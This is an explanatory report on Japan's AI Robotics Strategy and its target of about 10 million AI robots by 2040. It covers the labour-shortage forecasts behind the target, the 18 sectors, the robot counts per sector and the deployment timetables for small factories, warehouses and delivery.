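# Japan's target of 10 million AI robots by 2040 and the labor shortage behind it

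## What Japan announced and what counts as an AI robot

Japan's government aims to introduce about 10 million AI robots in the country by 2040. The target is part of the AI Robotics Strategy, a plan shared by several ministries and led by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). The strategy covers 18 fields of work, including manufacturing, logistics, construction, retail, elder care and defense. The ministries cite a shortage of workers as the reason for the target. Japan's population is aging and shrinking, and many industries and regions no longer have enough people for physical jobs. An AI robot is roughly a machine that uses AI to perceive its surroundings, decide what to do and act on a work site. The strategy doesn't define the term exactly, and the difficulty of the target depends a good deal on which machines count.

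### From the expert panel to the announcement

METI began in August 2025 with a study group of ten experts from universities, robot makers and start-ups, and published an outline that October. A second panel followed in January 2026. According to the briefing slides for its first meeting, METI's *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), the panel would draft a strategy and a plan for each field, and a conference of bureau-director-level officials from the ministries would adopt both and review them every year.

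That conference (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議) adopted the first version, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), on 26 March. It covered 16 fields, but neither it nor the Cabinet Secretariat's accompanying summary, *AIロボティクス戦略*, gave a total number of robots. The officials conceded that they had put together the annex of sector roadmaps in a short time, and promised to revise it in the spring. SEISANZAI Japan's *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026) reported that the government's growth strategy council already had the strategy's market goal before it on 10 March, so the ministries had a sales goal for Japanese firms before they said how many robots they wanted in Japan.

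In the amended strategy of 27 May, the ministries pledged to introduce AI robots "on the scale of" 10 million (1,000万台規模) by 2040. They also raised the number of fields to 18, adding medical care and a combined field for food service and food manufacturing. Roadmaps for these two fields did not yet exist when the ministries set the total. They will be published later, according to a note in the table of contents of the new annex, *各分野別のＡＩロボティクス実装ロードマップ* (2026).

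Most people heard of the target a month later. On 30 June the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, told reporters that METI would release the revised strategy that day. According to the ministry's record, *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026), the strategy "upholds the target of introducing approximately 10 million robots by 2040". The word "upholds" is consistent with the target dating from May. Akazawa also named Noetra, a company that will develop a Japanese AI model. Foreign reports began to appear on 1 July, and most of them presented the robot target and Noetra as a single story.

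The 10 million robots are the second of three goals. The first is for Japanese industry to win more than 30 percent of the world market for multi-purpose robots by 2040. The third is to grow the economy despite a falling population, while keeping essential services running and the core technology in Japanese hands. The ministries set no condition on who builds the 10 million robots, so an imported Chinese robot in a Japanese warehouse would count toward the second goal but not the first. A robot that a Japanese firm sells in Germany would count only toward the first.

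### Industrial, service and multi-purpose robots

METI's slides quote a 2006 definition of a robot as an intelligent machine system that combines sensors, a control system and a drive system. This definition is broad enough to include both welding arms and robot vacuum cleaners.

Two of the usual categories are defined by where the robot works. An industrial robot works in a factory and is usually a fixed arm. An engineer teaches it a series of movements, which it repeats with great precision. That precision requires someone to design the process, build fixtures that hold each part in the right position, and teach the arm again when the product changes. Service robots work outside manufacturing, where they clean shops, carry goods through warehouses or patrol buildings at night.

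Multi-purpose robots, the strategy's main focus, are defined by what they can do. The ministries use the term for mobile, autonomous machines that can adapt to varied tasks and surroundings, whether they move on two legs, four legs or a wheeled base. The category includes machines that both move around and handle objects. The categories overlap, so a wheeled robot with an arm that restocks shelves at night and then cleans the floor is both a service robot and a multi-purpose robot.

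Physical AI is the software side of an AI robot. Unlike a language model, which takes in text and produces text, physical AI takes in camera images, sound and sensor readings and produces movement. It has to do so in real time without hurting anyone. It also needs a body, so the ministries treat the AI, chips, motors and sensors as a single system.

A system integrator is a firm that designs, installs and adjusts robots for a particular site. A maker sells the robot arm, and the integrator works out where it should stand, how it will grip the customer's parts, how it connects to the conveyor and how to keep staff out of its way. The ministries want users to take over the simpler part of this work by instructing robots in ordinary language. They expect makers and integrators to keep the work that involves safety, legal compliance or complex design.

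### Where the scope ends

The strategy "centers on" multi-purpose robots, wording that leaves room for other kinds. METI's experts included self-driving cars and drones in their October 2025 outline. By March the ministries had removed both from the strategy's direct scope, reasoning that markets, technology and rules differ too much between fields. They kept only matters shared across fields, such as standards and training.

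The roadmaps do not follow this boundary strictly. The one for infrastructure maintenance describes "AI robots including drones" that already inspect some sites, and then discusses the aviation rules that restrict such flights. The agricultural roadmap lists milking, which is ordinarily done by a single-purpose machine. The construction tasks include excavation and loading, which are work for a self-driving digger, although METI's January slides had put self-driving construction machines in a separate box from humanoids and mobile robots with arms. The elder care roadmap even includes recording care data, for which the listed technology is partly a small computer with good image recognition. It seems fair to me to question whether that is a robot at all, and the 2006 definition, which includes a drive system, suggests that it is not.

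The published figures give little indication of which machines count toward the target. The roadmaps give 2040 figures for only seven of the 18 fields. Infrastructure maintenance and agriculture have no figures, so an outsider cannot tell whether the ministries counted drones or milking machines. Construction and building work share one figure, which is not broken down by type of machine.

The strategy's definition of AI robots includes wheeled and four-legged machines, so the 10 million are not all humanoids. The roadmaps point toward wheels for the coming years. Wheeled robots are already common on level floors, while legged ones still have trouble walking stably. The tasks that the ministries want to automate first, patrolling and moving things, rarely need legs. Carts, floor cleaners and arms on mobile bases will probably make up a large part of any total that Japan reaches. Some coverage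 could easily leave the impression that the plans are only about humanoids. Digital Today's *Japan to invest 100 trillion won in physical AI through 2040*, for example, presented a related investment plan as a push for humanoid robots. METI is partly responsible for this impression, since its January slides describe the multi-purpose market as centered on humanoids.

### What "introduce" could mean

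The target uses the Japanese verb 導入する, which means "to introduce" or "to install". The 10 million could therefore be either all the robots installed by 2040, including any scrapped by then, or only those in operation in 2040.

English-language reports mostly treat the 10 million as the number of robots in operation. Ticong's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (2026) does so in its title, and The Star's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) also describes the robots as "operating". TechRadar's *Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country* has "10 million additional robots", which is closer to a count of installations. The official wording also slightly favors installations. The Cabinet Secretariat's one-page list of measures, *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, bases the 10 million on each field's "target number of units introduced" (目標導入台数). This is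 weak evidence, and the ministries have not ruled out that the target refers to robots in operation.

The pace of deployment affects how much it matters whether the target counts all robots installed or only those still at work in 2040. If users install robots at a steady rate from 2027 to 2040 and each machine lasts seven years, a figure used only for illustration, they need to install about 714,000 a year to reach 10 million in total. To have 10 million at work at the end of 2040, they need to install about 1.43 million a year, twice as many, because every robot installed before 2034 will have worn out by then.

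The roadmaps, however, imply that deployment will speed up. Their figures for 2030, in the fields that have one, add up to only about 350,000 robots. Getting from there to 10 million in ten years would take growth of roughly 40 percent a year, so most of the robots would still be fairly new in 2040. With the same seven-year life, fewer than one million of the 10 million would have worn out. The ambiguity therefore matters a lot if deployment starts early and levels off, but rather little if most of it happens shortly before 2040.

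Whether the target includes existing machines with added AI could matter more. A note in the roadmaps lists combining AI with existing machines as a further direction for AI robotics, alongside robots that communicate with people. The manufacturing roadmap includes machine tools that use AI to choose cutting conditions and production equipment that uses AI to predict its own breakdowns. If such upgrades count, factories can add to the total with hardware they already own, which makes the target much easier to reach. Reaching it would also do less to relieve the labor shortage, because adding AI to a machine tool that already cuts metal may save only part of one worker's time.

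The strict reading, that only multi-purpose robots count, has support too. In the passage on monitoring progress, the ministries promise numerical targets for multi-purpose robots in each field, but the 10 million are "AI robots" and, in METI's English record, simply "robots". Under the strict reading, industry has to supply 10 million multi-purpose robots, and in January METI did not yet see large domestic demand for them. The milking machines would not count, and the diggers probably wouldn't either.

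### What force the target has

The strategy is a policy document, not a statute. It does not require anyone to buy a robot, and it contains no penalty for missing the target. It does place a duty on the ministries. METI's slides describe the conference as a framework of about ten years in which the ministries responsible for each industry, or for public purchasing, draw up the roadmaps and carry them out. They may revise the roadmaps "as necessary". In the amended strategy's list of goals, the ministries "will introduce" the robots (導入する), but in its chapter on the roadmaps they "seek to" introduce them (導入を図る).

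The budget for meeting the target is just as unsettled. According to a note under the roadmaps' basic principles, officials estimated the field targets on the premise that they can make full use of the policy resources they need. The figures are therefore estimates of what Japan could reach with enough support, and that support is not yet certain. The Cabinet Secretariat's list of measures includes help with investment in mass production, support for users and steady public orders, but it gives no amount for any of them.

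The press reported much larger sums in June. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040* (2026) gave a government projection of more than 370 trillion yen for 17 strategic fields, and Digital Today gave 10.5 trillion yen for physical AI. Both figures combine public and private money over about 14 years, and neither is a budget for buying robots.

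## The worker shortage Japan expects by 2040

The shortage stems from falling births. Japan had about 2.1 million births in 1973, the peak of its second baby boom, and fewer than 700,000 in 2024. A higher birth rate could not add workers by 2040, because a child born in 2027 will be only 13 then. The large generation born in the early 1970s will turn 65 in the second half of the 2030s, so the working-age population will shrink fastest just before 2040.

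Japan had 123.8 million people in October 2024. The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, a government body, expects 112.8 million in 2040 under the medium assumptions of its 2023 projection. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the fall as almost 11 million. The institute expects the population aged 15 to 64 to drop from 75.1 million in 2020 to 62.1 million in 2040, while the population aged 65 and over grows from 36.0 million to 39.3 million. That would leave about 1.6 people of working age for every older person, down from 2.1 in 2020.

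Japan's working-age population has shrunk, but the number of workers has not fallen so far. In October 2026, 69.0 million people had jobs, the most since comparable records began in 1953, according to 日本時事新聞's *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多* (2026). Employment has held up because a larger share of people aged 15 and over have a job or are looking for one. Among women, this participation rate rose from 48.5 percent in 2010 to 54.2 percent in 2022, according to *2023年度版 労働力需給の推計（速報）* (2024) by JILPT, a public labor research institute that makes projections for the labor ministry.

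The record number of workers does not mean that total hours worked are also at a record, though. Fujita (2023) pointed out in *人手不足の現状と今後の展望*, a report for Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting, that hours per worker have been falling, partly because more people hold part-time and other non-regular jobs.

Retirees no longer work, but they still need nurses, care workers, delivery drivers and shop staff, often more than they did before. In all of JILPT's scenarios, employment in health and welfare grows from 9.0 million in 2022 to between 9.9 and 11.1 million in 2040, while manufacturing employment falls. The shortage is the difference between the number of workers employers want and the number they can get, and forecasters disagree widely about both.

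### Estimates of the gap in 2040

The most pessimistic forecast comes from the Recruit Works Institute, part of the staffing and job-advertising group Recruit. Its *未来予測2040 労働供給制約社会がやってくる* (2023) projects a shortage of 3.4 million workers in 2030 and 11 million in 2040.

The researchers estimated demand for workers in each industry from its output, wages and working hours. For supply, they estimated labor force participation rates by age and sex and multiplied them by the projected population. The model also let a tight labor market raise wages, which then affected both supply and demand. They fitted the equations to data up to 2019 and assumed almost no economic growth. They projected demand for 68.7 million workers in 2040 and a supply of 57.7 million.

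Recruit Works expects the largest gaps in hands-on jobs. Employers would lack 25 percent of the care workers they need, 24 percent of drivers and other transport workers, and 22 percent of construction workers, but only 7 percent of office, technical and professional staff together. *人的資本経営に求められる労働需給将来推計* (Matsuoka and Hayakawa, 2026) also gives a shortage of about 11 million workers, using a separate estimate by the Nomura Research Institute.

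METI's own projection is quite different. In the revised version of June 2026, *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について*, officials expect the number of people in work to fall from 67.1 million in 2022 to 63.0 million in 2040, without a large overall shortage. They assume that AI, robots and better-trained staff will do the work of about 2 million people. The trouble is that workers will have the wrong skills or live in the wrong places:

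- Japan would have 4.4 million more office workers than it needs.
- It would have 2.6 million too few on-site workers, a group that covers factory, construction and service jobs, among others.
- It would also lack 3.4 million engineers and IT specialists able to put AI and robots to use.

The last figure is awkward for a robot strategy because it exceeds the shortage of on-site workers that the robots are meant to ease. METI adds that faster progress in AI could further increase the need for these specialists.

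Geography makes the mismatch worse, because surplus workers may live hours away from the vacancies. Greater Tokyo would have a surplus of 1.9 million people, mostly office workers, while the rest of the Kanto region would be short of 900,000.

METI and Recruit Works also disagree about which industries will be short of workers. METI expects the shortage of on-site workers to be concentrated in manufacturing, at 2.6 million, and in farming, forestry and fishing, at 1.1 million. Together these exceed the national shortfall because some other industries have a surplus. METI expects transport and postal services, for instance, to have 260,000 more on-site workers than they need, whereas Recruit Works expects a shortage of one million drivers and other transport workers, a quarter of the number needed. The two organizations group jobs differently, but that can hardly explain such a large difference.

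JILPT's official projections don't include a worker shortage because JILPT reasons that labor supply and demand balance in theory. It models the adjustment and reports the resulting number of workers. It projects a labor force, including the unemployed, of between 60.0 and 67.9 million in 2040, depending on growth and participation.

| Projection | Workers available in 2040 | Workers needed in 2040 | Economic growth assumed |
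|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit Works | 57.7 million | 68.7 million | Almost none |
| METI | 63.0 million | About the same in total, but in different jobs | 1.7 percent a year after inflation |
| JILPT, low case | 60.0 million | In balance by design | Near zero per person |
| JILPT, middle case | 65.4 million | In balance by design | Moderate |
| JILPT, high case | 67.9 million | In balance by design | High |

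### Why the estimates differ

METI expects about 5.4 million more workers than Recruit Works does and about 5.6 million fewer jobs to fill. Supply and demand therefore each account for roughly half of the difference between their forecasts.

Part of the difference in supply arises because Recruit Works used an older population projection, from 2017, in which 59.8 million people are aged 15 to 64 in 2040, 2.4 million fewer than in the 2023 version. Assumptions about how many people choose to work matter more. METI drew on JILPT's middle case, in which more women and older people take jobs. JILPT's low and high cases differ by 7.9 million workers, and most of that gap comes from labor force participation. In 2040, about 80 percent of women aged 30 to 59 are in the labor force in the low case and 90 percent in the high case. Among people aged 70 and over, the share is 16 percent in the low case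 and 25 percent in the high case.

METI assumes much faster economic growth than Recruit Works but projects that Japan will need fewer workers, because it expects productivity to grow faster than output. In METI's main case, output grows by 1.7 percent a year and productivity, or output per unit of labor, grows by 2.3 percent, so the need for labor shrinks by about 0.6 percent a year.

The 11 million figure is sensitive to productivity growth. By a rough calculation, if productivity grew one percentage point a year faster than Recruit Works expects from 2022 on, and output stayed the same, employers would need about 57.4 million workers in 2040 instead of 68.7 million, which would close the whole gap. In practice, higher productivity would also raise incomes and spending, so some of the demand for workers would return.

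METI's main case depends on annual business investment rising to 200 trillion yen by fiscal 2040. Fukao (2025), in *AI・ロボット技術の進展と2040年産業構造の推計*, describes the model behind it, which estimates the effect of AI and robots separately for each industry and occupation. The ministry's forecast of a balanced labor market therefore already includes a good deal of automation and does not show what would happen without robots.

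A smaller shortage can also result from slow growth. In METI's second case, investment stays flat, as it has for 30 years. Output grows by only 0.1 percent a year and productivity by 1.2 percent, so the need for labor falls by about 1.1 percent a year, slightly faster than the working-age population. Japan could avoid a general shortage, but it would be much poorer than with high investment. As industry minister, Muto (2025) presented both cases in *2040年の産業構造・就業構造推計について*. The economy would be worth 607 trillion yen in 2040 with flat investment and about 1,000 trillion with high investment, both before adjusting for inflation.

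The size of the shortage also depends on wages. When pay rises, some people take jobs who otherwise would not work, and some employers buy machines or cut jobs that are no longer worth the cost. Any estimate of missing workers therefore assumes a certain level of pay. In the Recruit Works projection, wages respond to a tight labor market, but not enough to prevent 11 million jobs from going unfilled. JILPT says wages in its labor supply and demand model also affect demand, and in its projections the market clears.

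Japan's workforce has exceeded earlier forecasts, which gives some reason to doubt the gloomier numbers. In 2015, Recruit Works' *2025年 働くを再発明する時代がやってくる* predicted that 60.9 million people would have jobs in 2025, but the actual figure was more than 7 million higher. JILPT's *平成 25 年度 労働力需給の推計* (2014) projected a labor force of 62.9 million in 2030 even in its best case, but in October 2026 more than 70 million people were working or looking for work. Employment has already passed the 68.6 million that JILPT's more recent high case gives for 2030.

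All these forecasters underestimated how many women and older people would take jobs. They may do so again, but fewer potential workers are left in these groups. The steepest fall in the working-age population is also still to come, so a decade of overly pessimistic forecasts is weak evidence that the 2030s will turn out well.

### Where employers lack workers now

National figures for 2026 show a tight labor market but hardly an emergency. In October there were 119 job openings for every 100 applicants, and unemployment was 2.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct* (2026).

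The number of openings per applicant varies widely between jobs. *人手不足の全体像* (Akinai, 2026) cites labor ministry data for August, when there were 8.25 openings per applicant for work on the structural frames of buildings, 3.89 in care services and 0.29 in general office work, which had more than three applicants for each job. Akinai argues that Japan's problem is more a mismatch between the jobs people want and the jobs that are open than an overall lack of workers. METI forecasts a similar pattern for 2040, with too many clerks and too few people for physical work.

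Employers report shortages more widely than these ratios suggest. In an October survey by the credit research firm Teikoku Databank, 53.6 percent of companies said they had too few regular employees, close to the record of 53.9 percent set in November 2018. Among makers of transport machinery, the share was 69.2 percent, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *正社員不足の企業53.6％、10月で5年連続5割超* (2026). Such surveys measure how managers feel about staffing, and managers may say they want more staff even if they would not raise wages to hire them.

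Teikoku Databank counted a record 441 bankruptcies caused by labor shortages in fiscal 2025, about 1.3 times as many as the year before. According to PR Times' *Labor Shortage Bankruptcies Reach 441, Up 1.3x from Previous Year* (2026), the rise was especially marked in construction, road freight, elder care, restaurants and temporary staffing. In 118 cases, the company failed after employees or executives left.

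A separate count by a rival firm, Tokyo Shoko Research, is also rising. It found 237 such failures in the first half of 2026, up 37.7 percent from a year earlier, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Jan.-June Biz Failures Top 5,000 for 1st Time in 12 Yrs* (2026). They made up less than 5 percent of the 5,346 bankruptcies in that period. The monthly figures vary a lot, from a record 63 in July to 32 in August.

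### The government's argument for robots

The AI Robotics Strategy does not rely on any of these forecasts. Its main text describes the shortage as "structural" but does not give the number of missing workers. The target of 10 million robots is close to Recruit Works' forecast of 11 million missing workers, but nothing in the strategy indicates that officials derived one from the other.

The ministries want robots to keep essential services running. They name manufacturing, logistics, construction, elder care, security, waste disposal, disaster response and defense as fields where the work is heavy or dangerous and workers are scarce. If nobody takes these jobs, the harm extends well beyond the employer, because a region without drivers or care workers becomes difficult to live in.

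Robots are also meant to change the jobs that remain. They would take over dangerous and exhausting tasks, so workers could move to work that adds more value. Lighter work would also open these jobs to a wider range of people. Robots would then both reduce the forecast demand for workers and increase the forecast supply.

The third part of the argument is about growth. The ministries say the lack of on-site workers is beginning to limit what companies can produce, so an economy with a falling population can keep growing only if each worker produces more. They also see an advantage in Japan aging before most other countries, because its employers should want robots sooner, and Japanese makers could learn from these first customers and sell the resulting robots abroad.

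The argument is strongest for jobs that remain hard to fill even when employers offer decent pay and conditions. METI's forecast fits it only partly. The forecast projects worker shortages in factories and on farms, as the strategy suggests, but not in logistics, which the ministries list among the fields with severe shortages.

### Would higher pay solve the problem?

Many economists would question whether this is a shortage. If a restaurant cannot find cooks at 1,200 yen an hour, it may be offering too little. In an ordinary market, the wage would rise until enough people applied or the restaurant decided it needed fewer cooks. On this view, a shortage that lasts for years is partly a sign that something has kept pay from rising.

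In 2023, employers felt the shortage more strongly than before the pandemic, yet wages after inflation fell by 2.5 percent, according to the labor ministry's white paper *令和６年版 労働経済の分析* (2024). Workers in short supply can normally demand higher pay. Working conditions are also poor in many fields that lack staff. Akinai reports illegal overtime at 54.7 percent of the transport businesses that labor inspectors visited.

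The objection also weakens Recruit Works' figures for individual jobs. To estimate the number of drivers or care workers in 2040, its researchers assumed that each occupation's share of the workforce would keep changing at the rate it did between 2015 and 2020. They did so because people leave jobs with bad conditions whether or not demand is growing. The projected shortage of drivers therefore partly reflects the assumption that driving will remain as unattractive as it was in the late 2010s.

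Employers reply that many of them can't afford to pay more. Nakamura (2026), in *企業倒産動向の現状整理と先行きへの示唆*, a report for the Daiwa Institute of Research, found that labor-intensive businesses such as hotels and restaurants are burdened by high labor costs and have not managed to pass enough of them on to customers. Care homes have even less freedom to raise prices, because the government sets most of their fees.

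In July 2026, 36 of the 63 labor-shortage bankruptcies involved rising labor costs, more than twice as many as a year earlier (Jiji Press, *Japan July Bankruptcies Hit 13-Year High*, 2026). A month later, Tokyo Shoko Research warned that "overly ambitious wage hikes" could further strain companies' cash (Jiji Press, *Japan Aug. Corporate Bankruptcies Hit 14-Year High at 830*, 2026).

Bankruptcies are only a partial argument against relying on higher wages. When a company fails because it cannot pay the going rate, its workers become available to companies that can, which is how higher wages are supposed to relieve a shortage. But the adjustment is painful, and where the failed business was the only bus company or care home in town, customers may lose a service they need.

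With unemployment at 2.4 percent, higher pay mostly moves workers from one employer to another. A builder who raises wages will largely attract people who already have jobs, leaving their previous employers short of staff. Higher pay can bring in some people who are not working, and immigration can add others, but neither changes the age structure.

METI forecasts a surplus of 4.4 million office workers in 2040. Better pay for physical work is one way to persuade some of them to switch. Many would need retraining, and many would have to leave Tokyo.

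METI officials want essential services to use labor-saving equipment so that each worker produces more and employers can afford higher wages. In their main scenario, wages after inflation grow by 1.3 percent a year until 2040. But as Recruit Works notes, automation does not spread where people can do the job better and more cheaply, so low pay in care homes and restaurants makes it harder to sell them robots.

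## The 18 sectors and the work planned for robots

The 18 fields are small-batch manufacturing, shipbuilding, logistics, civil engineering, building, infrastructure maintenance, retail, hotels, food service and food manufacturing, medical care, elder care, security, farming, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, police work and defense. Small-batch manufacturing means factories that make many different products in small numbers. The list leaves out housework and mass production, where conventional industrial robots already work well. The ministries hope that robots will spread to housework later, but the target of 10 million does not depend on that.

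Officials chose the sectors by assessing how feasible robots are in each and how large demand could become. The ministries in charge of each industry and METI's expert panel then discussed the choice. The list includes both industries with millions of workers and services such as the police, where only a few public bodies would buy robots.

### Robot numbers by sector

The table gives the robot numbers from the May roadmaps published by the conference of ministries (ＡＩロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議). Elder care has a figure only for 2040.

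| Sector | Robots by 2030 | Robots by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | 160,000 | 2,210,000 |
| Logistics | 80,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Retail | 70,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Elder care | No figure | 700,000 |
| Civil engineering and building | 30,000 | 620,000 |
| Security | 7,000 | 190,000 |
| **Sum of the published figures** | **347,000** | **6,850,000** |

Manufacturing, logistics and retail together account for 5.34 million robots, more than half of the national target. According to the retail roadmap, the distribution industry, which includes shops, employed about 15.4 percent of Japan's workers in 2024. That is a little over 10 million people, so the retail target amounts to roughly one robot for every seven workers in the industry.

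The published figures do not account for roughly 3.15 million of the robots. Nine fields have a roadmap but no figure for robots: shipbuilding, infrastructure maintenance, hotels, farming, forestry, waste disposal, disaster response, police work and defense. Roadmaps for the other two, food and medical care, were still to come.

The Cabinet Secretariat's list of measures bases the total on a target for each field, so the ministries may have unpublished estimates for these 11. They may also have added a rough allowance to reach a round total.

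Several of the 11 fields can contribute little. In the roadmaps for disaster response and police work, the ministries describe demand as limited mainly to fire departments, police forces and the military. Forestry and shipbuilding are small industries. Most of the missing robots would therefore have to work in food, medical care, farming, hotels and infrastructure maintenance. If these five fields shared the 3.15 million equally, each would need 630,000, slightly more than the ministries plan for the construction industry.

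The roadmaps for food and medical care were on the agenda for a working-level meeting on 20 August 2026, along with budget requests for fiscal 2027. The agenda contains no robot numbers for either field. According to the minutes of the May conference, the agriculture ministry's representative said that restaurants and food factories already use machines for serving and production, but that these machines cannot yet do enough different jobs. The health ministry expected slower progress in medical care because of large problems with both the technology and the rules.

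It is also unclear how officials calculated the numbers they did publish, beyond their assumption of full policy support. The main text of the strategy mentions a "qualitative and quantitative" analysis of feasibility and potential demand, but neither it nor the roadmaps contain the calculation. A figure as precise as 2.21 million probably came from a formula, which could start from the number of missing workers, the number of workplaces or the hours people spend on each task.

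The same total can describe very different plans. The retail figure, for example, could mean ten robots in each of 153,000 shops or two in each of 765,000. Ten robots in one shop would have to be small, specialized and cheap, while two could be larger machines that restock shelves at night and clean in the morning. Without the formula behind a sector's total, it is hard to judge whether the number is cautious or overly optimistic, or to update it when robots improve.

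### Patrolling, moving things and fine hand work

The ministries divide the work into three classes, according to what the robot's body has to do.

- **Patrolling** (見廻る) means moving around a site and checking it. A security robot that follows a set route through an office building at night is a typical case.
- **Moving things** (モノを動かす) means lifting, carrying or arranging objects. It depends mainly on the equivalent of a person's arms and legs, and the objects and procedures vary little.
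- **Fine hand work** (指作業) depends on fingers and judgment. The worker has to pinch, knead or fit parts together with the right amount of force, while the objects vary in shape and position and exceptions are common.

The plan is for robots to start patrolling and moving things before 2030. They would start fine hand work later, from about 2030, because current robots lack the dexterity for it. Conventional robots can already do some of it, but they need so much programming and custom equipment that few users can afford them.

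A single job often includes both moving things and fine hand work. A warehouse worker who lifts sealed cartons onto a pallet is moving things, but picking a shirt, a glass bottle and a tube of cream from a shelf and packing them in one box requires fine hand work. A robot could therefore take over part of a job years before it can do the rest, and the employer would still need someone on the shift.

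Officials also want the first two classes to contain work that is still useful when the robot is slow or imprecise. Patrols meet this test, because a guard robot that takes 20 minutes longer on its round does little harm. Welding and painting, which the ministries also plan to automate early, fit it less well. A poor weld is a defect, and the manufacturing roadmap lists unstable weld quality and uneven paint as problems. The ministries probably included welding and painting because conventional robots already do both well once someone has taught them the path, so AI would mainly reduce the teaching.

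From the first two classes, the ministries selected eight tasks that many industries share:

1. Outdoor and partly outdoor inspection, such as measuring work on a building site.
2. Indoor inspection, such as patrolling an office building.
3. Outdoor and partly outdoor transport, such as carrying materials across a construction site.
4. Indoor transport, such as moving parts between the stages of production in a factory.
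5. Cleaning, at first in shops.
6. Loading, unloading and stacking goods on pallets.
7. Handling, such as taking cases from warehouse shelves or putting drinks on display.
8. Welding, painting and machining.

Robots take on each task first in industries where companies have begun to develop or introduce them. Developers then adapt the same machines for harder settings. Indoor transport, for instance, begins on the flat floors of warehouses and factories, then moves to hotels, where robots must be able to call an elevator and withstand water and dirt. In a care home, a robot carrying meals must also give way to frail residents and move through narrow spaces.

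The ministries track this process with a list of nine shared technical problems, including recognizing objects reliably, generating movements without manual teaching, moving safely among people and gripping objects securely. Each entry in the technology maps lists, by letter, the problems that developers still have to solve. Factory and warehouse transport have the same four problems, so a company that solves them for one customer has a good chance of selling to the other.

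The approach should save money where the work is similar. Navigation software for an office patrol would be a good start for a hotel patrol. But some of the eight categories are so broad that their tasks have little in common. "Handling" includes both placing bottles on a shelf and digging soil with an excavator, and a developer will not learn much about excavators from building a robot that shelves drinks. Spraying crops counts as inspection, and milking cows appears under indoor transport.

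### The timetable for five industries

The ministries sort the tasks in each roadmap by when they expect robots to do them. The table below covers the industries with a 2030 target. It lists construction as two fields, as the ministries do.

| Field | Within one or two years | By 2030 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-batch manufacturing | Welding, painting, carrying parts between processes | Feeding parts to machines, machining, finishing, inspection, shipping | Assembly, changing equipment over to a new product, packing |
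| Logistics | Carrying goods in warehouses, loading, stacking pallets, picking whole cases | Unloading, putting goods into storage, picking single items from a small range, delivery | Picking single items from a large range, packing |
| Retail | Restocking drinks, cleaning floors | Restocking other goods, cooking | Checkout, cleaning equipment |
| Civil engineering | Carrying materials short distances | Digging, loading, surveying, inspecting structures, clearing snow | Paving, compacting soil, running whole projects |
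| Building | Marking out floor plans, measuring and recording | Carrying materials, cleaning | Structural frames, exteriors, interiors, building services |
| Security | Patrols | Watching car parks, controlling entrances | Still under review |

The first column lists work where development or introduction "has already begun", which could mean anything from a prototype to a product on sale, so it doesn't show that robots are already doing these jobs. The roadmaps do not give the number of robots already at work in them or the hours of labor they save, so there is no baseline for measuring progress toward the 2030 targets.

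All five industries have trouble finding people who understand both robots and the work on site. In other respects, their problems are quite different.

### Small factories

Many small manufacturers supply parts to large companies that demand low prices, high quality and quick delivery. Workers have to reset the machines for each new product, and a conventional robot would have to be reprogrammed too.

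The robot is only part of the cost. A factory may also have to rearrange its floor, change its production process and connect the robot to machines from several makers. A large car plant can spread these costs over hundreds of thousands of identical parts, but a workshop that makes 50 of one part and 200 of another cannot. Some factories also lack the space to expand. A government bill before parliament in May 2026 would let local authorities require less green space on factory sites.

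Developers first want to reduce the cost of switching between products. In welding, software would find the seam, plan the torch's path and correct that path if the part is slightly out of place. In painting, the robot would recognize each object's shape and direction and check the finished surface. In transport, the main problems are narrow aisles, people who step in the way, and robots that block each other or travel empty.

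Some food makers are automating work without a multi-purpose robot. *ロボットフレンドリーな環境構築支援事業（食品分野）* (Japan Robot Association, 2025) describes a METI-backed project in which eight food makers worked with 13 main technology suppliers to develop robot systems that fill trays with cold side dishes, noodles, fried food, ordinary boxed lunches and sushi. The noodle work included installation at a factory. The companies also developed robots that add small sachets and chopped spring onions.

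The project shows that robots can handle soft, irregular food in a real factory when engineers design the whole line around it. But it used a separate system for each of five types of meal, and the ministries want multi-purpose robots to replace that kind of custom engineering. The project also involved eight makers and 13 suppliers, which is a lot of expertise for an industry full of small firms to assemble.

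For assembly, which comes later, the ministries want robots that generate new movements for each product, so that a factory needs fewer machines. They expect this to make automated assembly affordable. Success would lower the number of robots per factory, even though the national target counts robots. It might be better to count the hours of work that robots take over, although that would be much harder to measure.

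### Warehouses and delivery

Robots are easier to introduce in logistics because warehouses are controlled spaces with mostly level floors, and many goods come in boxes. In a January 2026 paper on labor-saving needs, the Cabinet Office named manufacturing and logistics as early commercial markets for humanoid robots sold to businesses. But robotic carts, arms and forklifts could do much of the early carrying and stacking.

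Even boxes are hard for robots to handle because they differ in size and strength, and a gripper that holds one securely may crush the next. Drivers do not always park trucks in the same place, so the loading robot has to find the edge of the cargo bed each time. Workers know from experience how to fill a truck without wasting space or damaging goods. The ministries want to replace this knowledge with weight sensors and software that simulates the load before the robot moves anything.

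The commercial problem is that small warehouse operators may not handle enough goods to pay for robots. A warehouse often needs several robots before they save any labor, and they must be linked to its inventory system and maintained regularly. Small operators' volumes also rise and fall during the year, and a robot bought for one shipper's boxes may stand idle if that shipper changes its packaging or moves its business elsewhere.

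Labor-shortage bankruptcies in logistics reached a record 52 in 2025, the second-highest number of any industry, according to the logistics roadmap. A firm close to bankruptcy is poorly placed to make a large investment in robots. A METI official told the May conference that smaller companies need support that reduces their risk. Renting robots by the month or paying for each box moved would shift part of that risk to the supplier.

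Delivery is much harder for robots than warehouse work. A robot has to cross public spaces, deal with steps and narrow paths, hand over the parcel and decide what to do if nobody is home. The ministries still plan for delivery robots before 2030, although they list the varied traffic and crowds on the last stretch to the customer as a longer-term problem. Early services will probably run only on simple routes.

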